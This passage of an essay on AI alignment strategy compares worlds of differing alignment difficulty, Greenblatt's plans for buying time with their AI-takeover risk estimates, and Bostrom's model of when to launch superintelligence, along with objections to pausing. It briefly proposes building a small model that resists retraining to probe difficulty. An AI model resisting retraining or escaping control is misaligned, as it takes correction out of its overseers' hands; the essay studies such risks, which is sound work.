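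Someone confident that alignment is easy may want to leave alignment research altogether, and *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* advises moving resources to misuse, economic effects and geopolitical problems. It argues that the risk of people misusing an aligned AI doesn't depend on how hard the AI was to align, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy. But World A needs only a level-two method and still has the lowest chance of success, so some of the resources moved out of research there should go into getting developers to use the method.

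### Should people find out how hard it is first?

Martin wrote in 2023 that strategies that are necessary in an easy world may be catastrophic in a hard one, so it would be valuable to know which world we are in. Suppose people think Worlds A, B and C are equally likely and can take only one of the three actions. Raising uptake is the best choice, with an average chance of success of 43.5%, compared with about 39% for the delay and about 34% for doubling the pace. If people could learn which world they were in before choosing, the average would be 57%.

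The investigation can be slow. If it took two years while ordinary alignment research continued, the average would still be about 55.5%. But it has to be fairly reliable. If it identified the wrong world half the time, acting on its result would be no better than raising uptake without investigating.

The essay that measured difficulty as a ratio of years argues that this kind of research may be more important in the short term than trying to solve alignment. Its author expects it may be much easier to discover that alignment is hard than to align anything. Researchers could turn the arguments about superintelligence into predictions about weaker systems, for example by trying to build a small model that resists retraining. Clear evidence would also help companies and governments agree on a halt if alignment turned out to be hard. If it is hard and the deadline is close, the author thinks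 the priority is to establish quickly that it is hard and convince everyone else.

If Hubinger is right that easy and hard worlds look much the same at this stage, the proposed experiments may not be able to tell them apart yet. The experiments would also mostly be about the technique threshold, so people in World A might learn that a level-two method is enough and relax, even though four out of five solutions there go unused. A useful investigation would also check how often companies apply the safety methods they already have.

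### Plans for buying time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. These plans are unrelated to the worlds that share their letters.

- Plan A: strong international cooperation provides ten years for large investments in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
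- Plan C: the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, and then quickly hands the work over to AI, perhaps in a rather improvised way.
- Plan D: the company has little interest, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing.

Plan E is for situations with even less political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still focuses on Plans C and D, presumably because he doubts there will be enough political will for Plans A and B.

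The plans differ in time and conduct, and the technical problem is the same in all of them. But persuading governments to adopt Plan A might not remove the whole 68-point gap, because countries may cooperate only after experiments reveal a serious danger, and those experiments might also help researchers solve the problem.

The three worlds show roughly what such periods are worth. If each one simply delayed the deadline, the chances of success would be:

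| Delay | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Nine months (the most under Plan C) | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Three years (the most under Plan B) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Ten years (Plan A) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Nine extra months raise the chance of success by less than four percentage points in every world. Ten extra years make success likely in B and C but hardly help in A. The real plans should do better, since they also involve more safety work and more careful developers.

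A short delay may help more if it comes at the right moment. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that under Plan C, developers should probably accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages so that they have more time later to make the handover to AI safe. It also says that waiting so long to pause probably brings a substantial risk of takeover before the pause. The advice therefore depends on how well developers can control AI systems they have not yet aligned.

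*Introducing Plan A* (2026) launched the AI Futures Project's own Plan A in July, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI down together. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses how the plan would deal with loss of control and concentration of power, and explains why even a long slowdown would still feel incredibly fast.

More time could also increase uptake. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If governments are that slow, a delay gives them a chance to pass laws before the deadline. If the four-year delay in World A also let governments raise uptake from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of success would be 47.5% instead of 19%.

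### Bostrom's timing model

Delay has a cost for people who would die before a superintelligence could cure them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to measure it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without it. After a successful launch, medicine would reduce their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now has a chance x of killing everyone, it gives people more expected years than never launching when:

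(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the model, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and s the rate at which the risk falls. The model's best time to launch is when the risk reaches:

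(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk falls to about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and 9.4 years if it is 50%. If the risk halves every year, the paper gives waits of 2.6 and 3.9 years respectively, with launch at a risk of about 3%.

In the model's first case, people launch a system with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because more safety work at that speed would save fewer expected years than people would lose by waiting. People wait longer if they care less about the distant future. For example, if they discount future years by 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

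Bostrom's more detailed version assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for perhaps another year, and slower after that. The best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. In some cases it is even worth speeding up development so that the period of very fast progress starts sooner.

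If people can test the system, Bostrom recommends launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. In his model, the chance of failing a test equals the risk of catastrophe. Such tests can usually expose a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The simple model works poorly for a problem like World C's, where the risk might not fall until researchers make the last discovery. Suppose a launch is completely safe after 16 years, and the risk stays the same until then. Using Bostrom's life expectancies, about a third of people would die while waiting. Waiting would still be better than launching now if the current risk is above about 32%. After ten years, waiting the remaining six would be better at any risk above about 14%. But people who had seen no fall in the risk for ten years might conclude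 that safety research was making no progress. Under the simple model, they should then launch immediately, even at a risk of 95%. They need to know whether the research is progressing towards a solution as well as how much the risk has fallen.

The results also depend on ignoring future generations. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if they reduce the risk of extinction and future people count. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says he would not argue that ignoring future generations is the correct view. Progress in ordinary medicine could also change the results. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without AGI.

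In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis implies no policy by itself, because nobody fully controls when AGI arrives and trying to change the date has other effects.

### Objections to delay

The most direct objection to delay is that people die while they wait. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or nearly 250 million over four years. Superintelligence would not have saved all of them, but anyone deciding whether to delay should count those it might have saved.

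A delay may also fail to give alignment researchers more useful time. If a four-year pause stopped the experiments they depend on, they would finish their work four years later too, and the chance of success would not change. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If this cancelled half of a four-year delay, the chance of success in World C would be 27% instead of 36%. Bostrom adds that people would then have had less opportunity to learn from living with weaker AI.

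Bostrom warns that a pause could push development towards less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could move it into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. In World B, a four-year delay raises the chance of finishing in time to 70%. But if less careful developers took the lead and this pushed uptake below about 0.64, the delay would lower the overall chance of success.

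The three measures leave out some possible harms of a pause. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control and make the future more totalitarian. Countries that suspect each other of cheating could come into conflict. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who expects these harms could oppose delay even while accepting that it raises the chance of solving alignment.

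Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and careful design could prevent some of them. Even an unsuccessful call for a pause might help, for example if governments funded safety research as a more acceptable alternative. He also worries that if a pause came too early, people could decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. This objection is stronger if AGI is decades away than if the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right.
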